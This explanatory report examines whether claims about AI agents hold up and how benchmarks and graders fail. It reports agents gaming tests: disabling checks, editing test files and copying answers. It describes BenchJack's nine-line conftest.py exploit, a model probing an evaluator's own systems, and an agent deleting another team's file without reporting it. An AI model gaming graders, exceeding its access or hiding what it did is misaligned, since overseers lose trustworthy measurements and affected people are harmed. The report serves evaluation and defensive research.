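Research agents now produce results that a laboratory can test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and that over 20% of the designs worked. The success rate ranged from 90% for one target to zero for another. Outside laboratories, including Adaptyv Bio, tested the designs. Anthropic chose the targets and wrote up the results, but it couldn't influence whether a protein bound to its target, so this is a fairly strong kind of developer's claim.

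Anthropic's next biological claim led to a dispute that laboratory work can't settle. On 23 September 2026, the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found an unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents first collected over 200,000 examples of reverse transcriptase, a type of enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. They narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, then to 20, and wrote reports on those 20 for people to read. One of these, which Anthropic named ART, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

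Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it a "Claude-led discovery". Anthropic says that people supplied only the initial prompt and the later laboratory work, and that the agents decided which candidates looked interesting. The laboratory work showed that infected bacteria copy the repeats into short RNA molecules. Nobody yet knows what the repeats do, and no experiment has shown ART editing a gene.

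Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished work had already described the same patterns: "It is essentially the same finding." Martínez Ron (2026), in *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado*, dates his description to 2022. Mestre had kept dissertation drafts and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account. He doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove it. He thinks the search more likely relied on much more existing knowledge and human guidance than the word "autonomous" suggests.

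Anthropic denied in September that it had trained Claude on users' transcripts and said its biology team could not access them, according to a New York Times story carried by The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be mostly true, because Claude could have found independently what Mestre had found earlier and never published. Dated drafts from Copenhagen would show who came first, but an outsider would need the full prompt and the search transcripts to tell how much the agents did by themselves. As of mid-October, nobody outside had been able to compare the two sides' evidence. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, told Recul's sources that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts", and noted that four of the six authors are senior molecular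 biologists. That makes expert guidance plausible but doesn't establish how much there was.

### Mythos Preview and software flaws

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported a large improvement in the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Because it considered the model dangerous, it gave selected organisations access first so that they could secure their own software. Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's claims were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence, treating finding flaws and exploiting them as separate claims.

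Epoch's analysis supported the claim about exploiting flaws. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models. Epoch explained that some tests had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and that on others both models scored near the maximum.

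Epoch had no good benchmark for finding flaws, so it looked at what happened in practice. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, which weakens this evidence, because older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

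The most informative case was curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding flaws than earlier tools. Epoch concluded that the model was very capable at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

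Much of the evidence Epoch reviewed came from companies with a stake in the answer. One of the four benchmarks behind most of the jump was Anthropic's own, and Anthropic had chosen the partner companies that supplied reports. METR's assessment of a later Mythos model also relied on information from Anthropic. But the UK's AI Security Institute ran independent tests, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. According to Quinn, the institute couldn't determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

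### A robot lawyer without a test

All the developers discussed so far had at least some evidence for their claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an automated legal service that it advertised as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, announced a complaint alleging that DoNotPay, by contrast, had offered its service as a substitute for a human lawyer's expertise without testing whether its output was as good as a lawyer's. The FTC also alleged that the company had not hired or retained lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

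The absence of testing was enough for the complaint, without proof that the legal documents were bad, because American advertisers need a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. DoNotPay settled for $193,000 without admitting wrongdoing and had to notify past subscribers. The final order, in early 2025, bars it from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

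That standard is quite demanding for anyone who advertises an agent as equal to a professional. A high benchmark score might not meet it. The direct test would be for lawyers to compare the service's output with other lawyers' work on the same set of typical customer problems.

### Why these cases don't give a rate of exaggeration

These cases can't be used to estimate how often developers exaggerate, because outsiders chose which claims to check and often chose ones that looked doubtful or were getting the most attention. Beel and colleagues say they picked the AI Scientist because of its "particularly bold claims" and the interest it had attracted. Answer.AI tried Devin because so many people were excited about it and so few had described using it. Regulators also have good reason to pick cases they expect to win.

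This kind of selection can greatly change the apparent rate of exaggeration. Suppose developers make 1,000 claims and exaggerate 100 of them. If outsiders check half of the exaggerated claims but only one in twenty of the sound ones, they will check 95 claims and find 50 exaggerated. That is more than half of the claims they checked, compared with a tenth of all claims.

The choice of which claims get checked can also favour developers. Epoch's GPQA comparison covered leading companies on a test that anyone can repeat, where exaggeration is risky and gains little. Outsiders can't easily check an agent they can't access, or one whose developer has published no figures, as is the case for most agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index. News coverage probably makes developers look worse, since a reporter has more to write about when a claim fails.

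The cases also differ in what counts as failure. The o3 score was probably accurate for a system that OpenAI didn't sell, Devin's benchmark score was compatible with a disappointing trial, and the ART dispute is about credit. Estimating how often developers exaggerate would require listing the claims made over some period, drawing a random sample, and deciding in advance what counts as exaggeration, which none of these checks did.

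| Claim | Outside check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA scores of eight leading models | Epoch AI reran the test | Held up, within 2.8 points |
| o3: over 25% on FrontierMath | Epoch AI tested the released model | About 10%, with a different model and set-up |
| GPT-6 Astra: 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3 | ARC Prize Foundation tested two scaffolds | Held up in a powerful scaffold (99.9%); 63% in the standard one |
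| Devin: an autonomous software engineer | Husain and colleagues tried 20 tasks | Failed: 3 successes, 14 failures, 3 inconclusive |
| AI Scientist: automated research at $15 a paper | Beel and colleagues ran 12 experiments | Cost held up; quality and autonomy did not |
| ART: a discovery led by Claude | Mestre disputes priority and autonomy | Unresolved |
| Mythos Preview: a leap in finding and exploiting flaws | Epoch AI reviewed public evidence | Held up for exploiting; unclear for finding |
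| DoNotPay: a substitute for a lawyer | FTC complaint | Settled; the FTC alleged that the company had no tests to support it |

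## How agent benchmarks are built and where they fail

Rerunning a benchmark, as Epoch AI did with GPQA Diamond, can show that a developer reported its score accurately, but not that the score is a good measure of ability, because a rerun repeats every fault in the tasks and the grader. Agent benchmarks have many such faults. The best-documented case is SWE-bench, whose scores developers have long quoted when launching models. OpenAI audited two versions of it in 2026 and withdrew its support for both.

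### From a GitHub issue to a scored task

Benchmark builders can pay experts to write tasks or collect work that people have already done. SWE-bench, released in 2023, uses existing work from 12 open-source Python projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. It pairs selected issues, which are reports of bugs or missing features, with the pull requests, or sets of code changes, that resolved them.

Issues from software projects are an easy source of realistic problems, but nobody wrote them as exam questions. Programmers often settle the details in long discussions, so the issue, the final code and the tests don't always match. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI attributes many faulty tasks to this mismatch.

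In SWE-bench, the agent gets the text of the issue as its instructions, along with the code as it stood before the fix. Tasks written by experts can have poor instructions too. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, observe that experts take so much context for granted that they leave out requirements without noticing. Sometimes the instructions are wrong. One task in Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark in which agents work by typing commands, called for a database query in PostgreSQL, but its tests were written for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

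The builders then specify the environment, usually a container, which is an isolated copy of an operating system with the right software installed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes how Epoch, in its own runs, cuts off network access and deletes all version history after the date of the issue, because the later history includes the human fix. Epoch also leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its machines. Among developers, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477 of the tasks and Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489. Scores reported under the same benchmark name can therefore come from slightly different sets of tasks, though leaving out 16 tasks can't change a score by more than 3.2 points and probably changes it far less.

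OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that SWE-bench grades an agent's code with two sets of tests. One set fails on the original code and should pass once the agent has fixed the issue. The other passes before the fix and should still pass afterwards, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent never sees either set, and it gets credit only if every test passes. The tests don't check whether the project's maintainers would accept the code.

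Builders also need to check that someone can solve the task. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a paper on maintaining Terminal-Bench, says that at minimum, a solution known to be correct should run reliably, along with the grader, within the benchmark's time and resource limits. In SWE-bench, the original fix, known as the gold patch, can serve as that solution. But the tests came from the same pull request as the gold patch, so a pass doesn't show that another programmer working from the issue text could write a fix that passes them.

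The opposite check is to run an agent that does nothing and make sure it fails. If a customer asks for a refund that company policy forbids, and the grader checks only that the database hasn't changed, an agent that never replies will pass.

A human baseline helps readers interpret an agent's score. For a fair baseline, people attempt the same tasks under the same conditions as the agent. People wrote SWE-bench's gold patches, but these don't provide a baseline because the original programmers could ask questions and adjust the tests to their own code. On the SpireClimb benchmark, agents play the strategy game Slay the Spire. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of its games at the hardest setting, more than any other model tested. That figure would be hard to interpret without the estimate that top human players win 85%, and an average player's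 rate would help too.

Finally, the builders decide how much to publish. If the tasks and solutions are public, outsiders can check them, but models can also learn the answers. In an early version of Terminal-Bench that Epoch AI described in 2025, each public task came with a human-verified solution. SWE-bench's solutions could not be kept secret because the fixes were on GitHub before the benchmark existed.

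### SWE-bench Verified and OpenAI's audit

OpenAI had a safety reason for wanting a better version of SWE-bench. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to do software engineering without help was a key part of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework. A benchmark that understated this ability could make a model look safer than it was. The original SWE-bench was likely to do so because some tests were too specific, many issues were vague, and some tests failed merely because of the operating system or Python version.

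OpenAI had software engineers (93, according to Epoch AI) review 1,699 SWE-bench problems, with three people judging each one independently. It kept 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which soon became a standard part of model announcements.

By February 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers examine each of the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently over 64 runs. The engineers found material flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4%), which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person.

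In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue didn't mention. A correct solution that used a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the issue didn't mention. One pull request had fixed three faults in a mathematical function, but the task described only one. Models often repaired that fault and then failed the tests for the other two. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

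The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI audited, which make up 27.6% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose them because o3, a strong model, kept failing them. Tests that reject correct answers make models fail, so this sample overrepresents such tests. Even if the other 362 problems are all sound, 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. That is 16.4%, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10%. The audit would also tend to miss tests that accept incomplete work, because those tests help o3 succeed and OpenAI didn't audit problems that o3 solved consistently.

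### Contamination

If all 82 flawed problems were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which made the company suspect contamination, meaning that test questions or answers were in the model's training data or somewhere it could look them up. In one problem involving the Django software, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

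To look for more evidence of memorization, OpenAI had GPT-5 prompt GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem in the set. GPT-5 had the answers and up to 15 turns to find a prompt that drew out memorized material. A model graded how much each attempt recovered, and people read the strongest examples. For some problems, all three models reproduced the gold patch or exact details of the task. Claude reproduced a code comment word for word. Gemini, given only a task's ID, produced the description and the fix with the right line numbers.

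This is good evidence that the models had seen some of the material, but OpenAI published only examples and did not say how many problems were affected, so the effect on scores is unknown. The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, and GPT-5.2 may have solved some of them by guessing well. Remembering public code is also partly a real skill, since an experienced Django programmer would know about `edit_only` too, and knowing it is useful to anyone working with Django. It doesn't help with a company's private code, where many customers want to use an agent.

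Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. If a test requires a function name that the issue doesn't state, an agent that can't work out the name can still pass by remembering it from training data. The more of these tasks a benchmark contains, the more its highest scores depend on memory.

Models can also look up answers during the test. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench. The model got about a quarter of its correct answers by reading the fixes in the project's version history. Deleting that history, as Epoch does, prevents this without changing the tasks.

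### SWE-bench Pro

After the February audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. OpenAI's contamination test had found fewer and milder cases in Pro, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch. But scores on Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI audited Pro too.

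This time OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automated filter read the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two ways. Agents investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. That process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming their own view before they saw the automated analysis, and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it.

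That 30% represents the whole benchmark better than the 59.4% represented Verified. It could still be too low, because the engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter let through. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another full audit and puts the share of unsolvable tasks lower, at 15–24%. The figures may differ partly because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

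The two OpenAI figures also show that agents can pass some of the broken tasks. If agents failed all of them, no score could exceed about 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must be passing at least a third of them. It might pass them because the tests are too lenient, because it guesses what the tests check for, or because it has seen the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. Models certainly got better at programming during those eight months, but we can't tell by how much from the 57-point rise.

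### Rejecting good work and accepting bad work

A grader can reject correct work, such as when a test requires `get_annotation`, or accept incorrect work, such as when a test covers only half of a feature. OpenAI found both errors in SWE-bench Pro. In 9.4% of all public tasks, the engineers most often chose lenient tests as the main problem, compared with 4.1% for the automated process. People easily confuse the two errors. For example, Wang, Li and colleagues write that OpenAI's February audit found tests that incorrect solutions could pass, but it actually found tests that correct solutions failed.

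The errors push the score in opposite directions. Let s be the share of tasks an agent really solves, r the share of correct work that the grader rejects, and a the share of incorrect work that it accepts. Then

score = s × (1 − r) + (1 − s) × a.

Suppose a weaker agent solves 30 of 100 tasks and a stronger one solves 90. If r is 10% and a is 20%, their scores are as follows.

| Grader | Weaker agent | Stronger agent | Gap |
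|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Rejects 10% of correct work | 27% | 81% | 54 points |
| Accepts 20% of incorrect work | 44% | 92% | 48 points |
| Makes both errors | 41% | 83% | 42 points |

When a grader rejects good work, the stronger agent loses more points because more of its work is good. Accepting bad work mostly raises the weaker agent's score. Both errors narrow the gap between the scores, so a buyer comparing the agents would underestimate the difference. The errors can also cancel out within one agent's score. An agent that solves 67 of 100 tasks would score about 67% with the last grader, even though that grader would misjudge about 13 of the 100.

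The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly across tasks, but in a real benchmark they are usually concentrated in particular tasks. Running the agent more times therefore won't average them out. If every agent fails the same broken tasks, their scores will be too low, but their ranking may hardly change.

The builders of Terminal-Bench 2.0 took more care than most. According to *Every benchmark is broken*, an outsider's audit, they spent an average of three hours of human review on each task and used an agent to look for ways to cheat. In an earlier paper on maintaining the benchmark, Buchanan, Linderman and Re nonetheless report defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some had inadequate limits on memory or disk space, and others had stopped working properly because outside software had changed since the release. Users reported many of the faults, and work by Z.AI, a Chinese developer with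 its own models on the benchmark, contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes.

The repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents, but the old and new rankings had a rank correlation of 0.958. Even a correlation that high corresponds to a typical move of one or two places among 19 agents. The old scores were good enough to distinguish strong agents from weak ones, but not to determine which of two adjacently ranked agents was better.

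### Auditing benchmarks with agents

Expert review is expensive, and three hours per task still wasn't enough, so researchers have started using agents to audit benchmarks. In May 2026 Wang, Bianchi and colleagues published Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads a benchmark and sorts its files into a standard form. A second agent reads each task's instructions, environment and tests, looks for conflicts between them, and cites the file that supports each finding. It can also read transcripts of earlier attempts, and on average it flagged more tasks as seriously flawed when it did.

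Researchers used a tool to check 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and found major issues in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was lowest for mathematics (13.2%) and coding (14.1%), where answers are relatively easy to check, and exceeded 40% for medicine and safety. In safety benchmarks, the largest share of the faults was in the grading, which often relies on rubrics and model graders.

An agent's verdict that a task is broken is only partly reliable. The researchers compared the tool's findings with repairs that Terminal-Bench's maintainers had made independently, and it had found 14 of 21 issues, or 17 counting partial matches. Human reviewers fully agreed with 73% of a sample of 56 major findings, or 91% counting partial agreement. The 25.7% figure therefore includes some false alarms and leaves out some real faults. Another tool, BenchGuard, attaches a confidence score to each finding, but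 *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) cautions that these scores are not true probabilities and that experts still have to decide.

Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, and changed some rankings. The increase is weak evidence that the tasks were broken, because removing any tasks that agents often fail will raise the average. The human review and the maintainers' repairs are better evidence.

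A cheaper approach uses statistics to find questions with odd patterns in the answers that many models have already given, and a model then screens those questions. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* reports that, across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the questions this method flagged had problems.

BenchJack, also from May 2026, is a tool that Wang, Li and colleagues built to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing any of the tasks. It maps how the grader works, scans for eight common types of flaw, and then writes a program that exploits them, using only information and actions available to a model in an ordinary run. On SWE-bench, the program needs only nine lines of code. The software that runs the tests automatically loads any file called `conftest.py`. SWE-bench restores the official test files before grading but leaves other files alone, so an agent can add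 a `conftest.py` that changes every result to a pass.

The researchers ran BenchJack on ten popular agent benchmarks and found 219 flaws. BenchJack achieved near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks. The most damaging flaws were in the overall design, where the agent and the grader shared an environment or the grader relied on results that the agent could alter.

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. The repairs stopped almost all the original exploits, but BenchJack found new ones on most of the benchmarks. Repeated repairs worked better on four benchmarks with sounder designs, bringing the share of exploitable tasks below 10% on each, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, which test the use of desktop software and websites. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable after a round of repairs, and the researchers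 think such benchmarks need a redesign.

These results show that agents could cheat on a benchmark, but not whether any have. Even when BenchJack can beat a benchmark completely, the scores on its leaderboard may have been earned honestly, and someone has to read the transcripts to find out.

### Epoch AI's benchmark reviews

In October 2026 Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews, which Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes as a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. Epoch grades a benchmark as Verified or Flawed, or says that it lacks the information to decide. Later that month Mantell and Stewart announced results for eight more benchmarks. One was Verified and three were Flawed. The builders of the other four hadn't published enough for an outside reviewer to reach a verdict.

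Epoch now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its site. A single label is easy to use, but the same one could apply to a benchmark that ranks agents well but understates all their scores and to one that an agent can beat by adding a file. Epoch also builds benchmarks, including FrontierMath and SpireClimb, so it has some stake in how people regard competing ones.

### Designs meant to last

Even a sound benchmark eventually stops being useful. According to Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a benchmark stays useful for months, rarely for as long as a year or two, and each harder replacement costs more to build. Builders have tried several ways to make benchmarks last longer, but each has drawbacks.

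One way to stop models from training on a benchmark's tasks is to keep the tasks secret. Verdent, a company that sells coding tools, reports in *What is SWE-bench Pro* that only 731 of the benchmark's 1,865 tasks are public. Another 858 are held back, and 276 come from private codebases. Models are much less likely to have trained on private code, but outsiders can't check those tasks for faults. OpenAI's audit covered only the public tasks. If the rest came from the same process, they may well have similar problems that outsiders haven't seen. Testing a model through its developer's servers also weakens secrecy, because it sends the developer the questions.

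Testing models on new tasks avoids the problem of answers already being in their training data. Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so that data includes a lot about it. To check SpireClimb, Epoch's researchers also had models play the game's sequel, which came out in 2026. GPT-6 Astra won 35% of its games at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with 17% in the original. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but Mantell and Stewart reasonably conclude that prior knowledge can't explain all of the models' success.

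Replacing tasks makes it harder to compare scores over time, and it can bring back the selection problem from OpenAI's February audit. Terminal-Bench-Science is a new set of scientific tasks whose difficulty was adjusted to challenge the newest models. In Terminal-Bench's published results for version 0.1, the best agent, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solved 30.0% of the tasks, which leaves plenty of room to measure progress. But models fail broken tasks as well as hard ones, so keeping the tasks that models fail also keeps more of the broken ones unless the builders review them carefully.

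Benchmark builders can also commission original tasks from professionals, keep them private and have people grade the results, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Human graders can accept a good solution that the task's author didn't think of, which a fixed test can't do. But human grading takes time and money, and it has to be repeated for each new model.

Agents' Last Exam uses code to grade professional work, which makes grading cheap and repeatable and avoids the biases of a model grader. However, someone has to define good work as a set of checks before seeing any answers. Code can confirm that a spreadsheet's totals are right or that a design file meets its specifications, but it is much less reliable for checking whether a memo gives sensible advice or a report omits the most important fact. The builders must either drop tasks that depend on such judgements or score only the parts that code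 can check. An agent can do well on those parts and still produce something that a professional would send back.

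## What the record of an agent's work reveals

A grader usually sees only what the agent submits. The transcript shows how the agent produced it, which can change what the score means. The agent may have copied a correct answer from a website, or passed the tests without doing the work. If the research agent that scored 92% cites a paper it never opened, its report can look just like one based on careful reading, but the transcript will have no record of it opening the paper.

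Transcripts also help to explain failures. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because AISI had misconfigured it. A score would have shown only that the model failed. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems.

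### What counts as cheating

Cheating means getting a passing score in a way the test's author did not intend to reward. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) distinguishes two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds information during the run that it wouldn't have in the real situation, such as a published answer. In grader gaming, the agent passes the scoring program's checks without doing the task.

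An agent can cheat in this sense without meaning to. NIST, the standards agency that CAISI belongs to, argues that the evaluator's intent is what matters for measurement, because a solution the evaluator did not intend makes the score measure something else, even if the agent broke no stated rule. Such solutions also make comparisons unfair to models that follow the spirit of their instructions.

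Other evaluators define cheating differently. AISI counts only actions that are outside a task's scope or forbidden by its rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also counts runs in which the grader wrongly rewarded an agent that used no trick, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. Cheating rates from different evaluators therefore may not be comparable.

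### How evaluators review transcripts

Evaluators first choose which runs to examine. Examining suspicious runs finds more cheating, but only a random sample shows how common it is. Small samples miss rare behaviour. If an agent cheats in 2% of its runs, an evaluator who reads 20 random transcripts has a 33% chance of seeing any cheating, and would need to read about 150 for a 95% chance.

Few teams can read 150 long transcripts closely, so teams usually have a model search all the runs and flag suspicious passages. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) checked a model in this role against human review in *EvilGenie* and found it highly effective when the cheating was unambiguous. The team then confirms or rejects each flag. This removes false alarms but doesn't catch what the model missed, so the team should also read some of the unflagged runs. Even if they read 50 of these and find no cheating,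 the true rate among unflagged runs could be as high as 6%.

Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, considers both human inspection and model judges potentially unreliable. The benchmark's tasks therefore contain planted shortcuts, and software can detect when an agent takes one. The resulting count is dependable for the planted shortcuts, but an agent may also find others that nobody planted.

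Once people have confirmed the cases, they classify them by the kind of cheating, whether it succeeded, and whether the agent or the task was at fault. They can then correct the score in more than one way. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study for the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 runs by 22 models on 23 hacking tasks. Under an ordinary prompt the models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting the cheated passes as failures lowers the average to 26.1%. That may be too harsh, since a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. Leaving the cheated passes out of the calculation gives about 31%. Rerunning those tasks with the shortcut closed would be the best way to find out whether the models could solve them, but it costs more.

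Whichever correction they use, evaluators should also publish the original score. Kouremetis gives both figures, which show that more than a third of the apparent success depended on cheating. The study also tested prompts telling the models not to cheat. The strictest prompt, which warned of automatic failure, reduced the study's measure of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still obtained some passes by cheating.

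### CAISI's review of its own logs

In November 2025 CAISI published a review of agent runs it had collected for other purposes. It built a model-based search tool, improved the tool over several rounds, and had people confirm every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

Some agents had looked up answers. In each of Cybench's 40 challenges, which come from past hacking competitions, the agent has to find a hidden string called a flag. CAISI found that GPT-5 had solved a challenge using a flag or walkthrough from the internet in three cases, and o3 in one. On two of the 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed after reading a newer version of the software that already contained a fix for the bug. CAISI had left internet access on so that agents could install the programs they needed. It had also left the solution to one Cybench challenge in a configuration file, and agents found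 it.

Other agents gamed the grader. o4-mini passed five SWE-bench tasks with code that satisfied the tests but clearly wouldn't have worked as a real fix. In one case the bug made an internal check fail, and o4-mini disabled the check. On CVE-Bench, agents are supposed to exploit a particular known vulnerability in a server, and the grader checks for the effect. Five models produced the right effect by other means. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by overwhelming it with data. Several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, which suggests those tasks needed repair.

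The effect on the SWE-bench scores was small. Five tasks out of 498 amount to one percentage point, and o3's two amount to 0.4. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. Every model tried to guess at least one Cybench flag, and none guessed correctly. Some models edited the test files on SWE-bench, which the benchmark restores before grading. These attempts don't affect the scores, but they suggest what the same agents might do without such protections.

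CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed cases. Kouremetis puts CAISI's rate on Cybench at 0.3% of runs and says the true rate is far higher. Kouremetis's own figure is 37.1% of passes, or about 15% of all runs. The two studies covered different sets of models and appeared eight months apart, so the gap could reflect more capable agents as well as a more thorough audit.

### An audit of 2,385 runs

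Shao and colleagues applied one procedure, HackDetect, to 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks. A filter first picks out events that might matter, such as an agent opening a private file. GPT-5.5 then judges whether the benchmark left a shortcut open, whether the agent used it, and whether that raised the score. It must cite the exact place in the record for each finding, and software rejects citations to events or files that don't exist. If an agent opens a hidden answer file but doesn't use it, HackDetect doesn't count the run as misleading.

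To measure HackDetect's accuracy, the researchers hand-labelled 53 runs from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems. In 38 of them, the agent had copied its answer from the paper on which the problem was based. HackDetect flagged 29 of these 38 runs and wrongly flagged two others. Its precision, the share of its flags that were right, was therefore 0.94, and its recall, the share of real cases it flagged, was 0.76. With only 38 cases, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.61 to 0.87. HackDetect's results matched the human labels on all 21 labelled runs from another benchmark.

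It found misleading scores in 67.0% of the Frontier Science runs and 66.7% of the AutoLab runs. The rate was 21.7% or lower in every other set of runs, and zero in five of them. The Frontier Science figure covers only runs that passed. The two models tested there made 960 attempts and passed 494, of which 331 were misleading, so about a third of all attempts earned credit through a shortcut. One of the two models was GPT-5.5, which was also the judge.

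For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers audited runs selected because they looked suspicious, so the rates of misleading scores don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. Four of the five sets with no misleading scores came from internal test suites, which outsiders can't easily inspect.

Shao and colleagues measured how much a shortcut raised the score in five cases where they had a fair comparison. On a scale from 0 to 1, the inflation ranged from 0.447 to 1.00. The smallest was on Frontier Science, where runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the others 0.403. The largest came from the empty submission that received full marks. Two of the five comparisons came from the builders of another benchmark, and a third used a shortcut that Shao and colleagues set up as a probe. The cases show that a shortcut can account for most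 of a score, but they don't establish the average inflation across agent benchmarks.

Many of the agents' actions were ordinary, such as searching the web. In another probe, a benchmark timed a program on the same inputs it had used for a practice run. An agent stored the answers during the practice run and looked them up during the timed one. Programmers often reuse stored results, so a reviewer who read only the agent's code might have thought this was a good way to make the program faster. The reviewer would also have needed to know how the benchmark took its timings to see the problem.

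### Cheating rates by model

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. It reports how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks, measured as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

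| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

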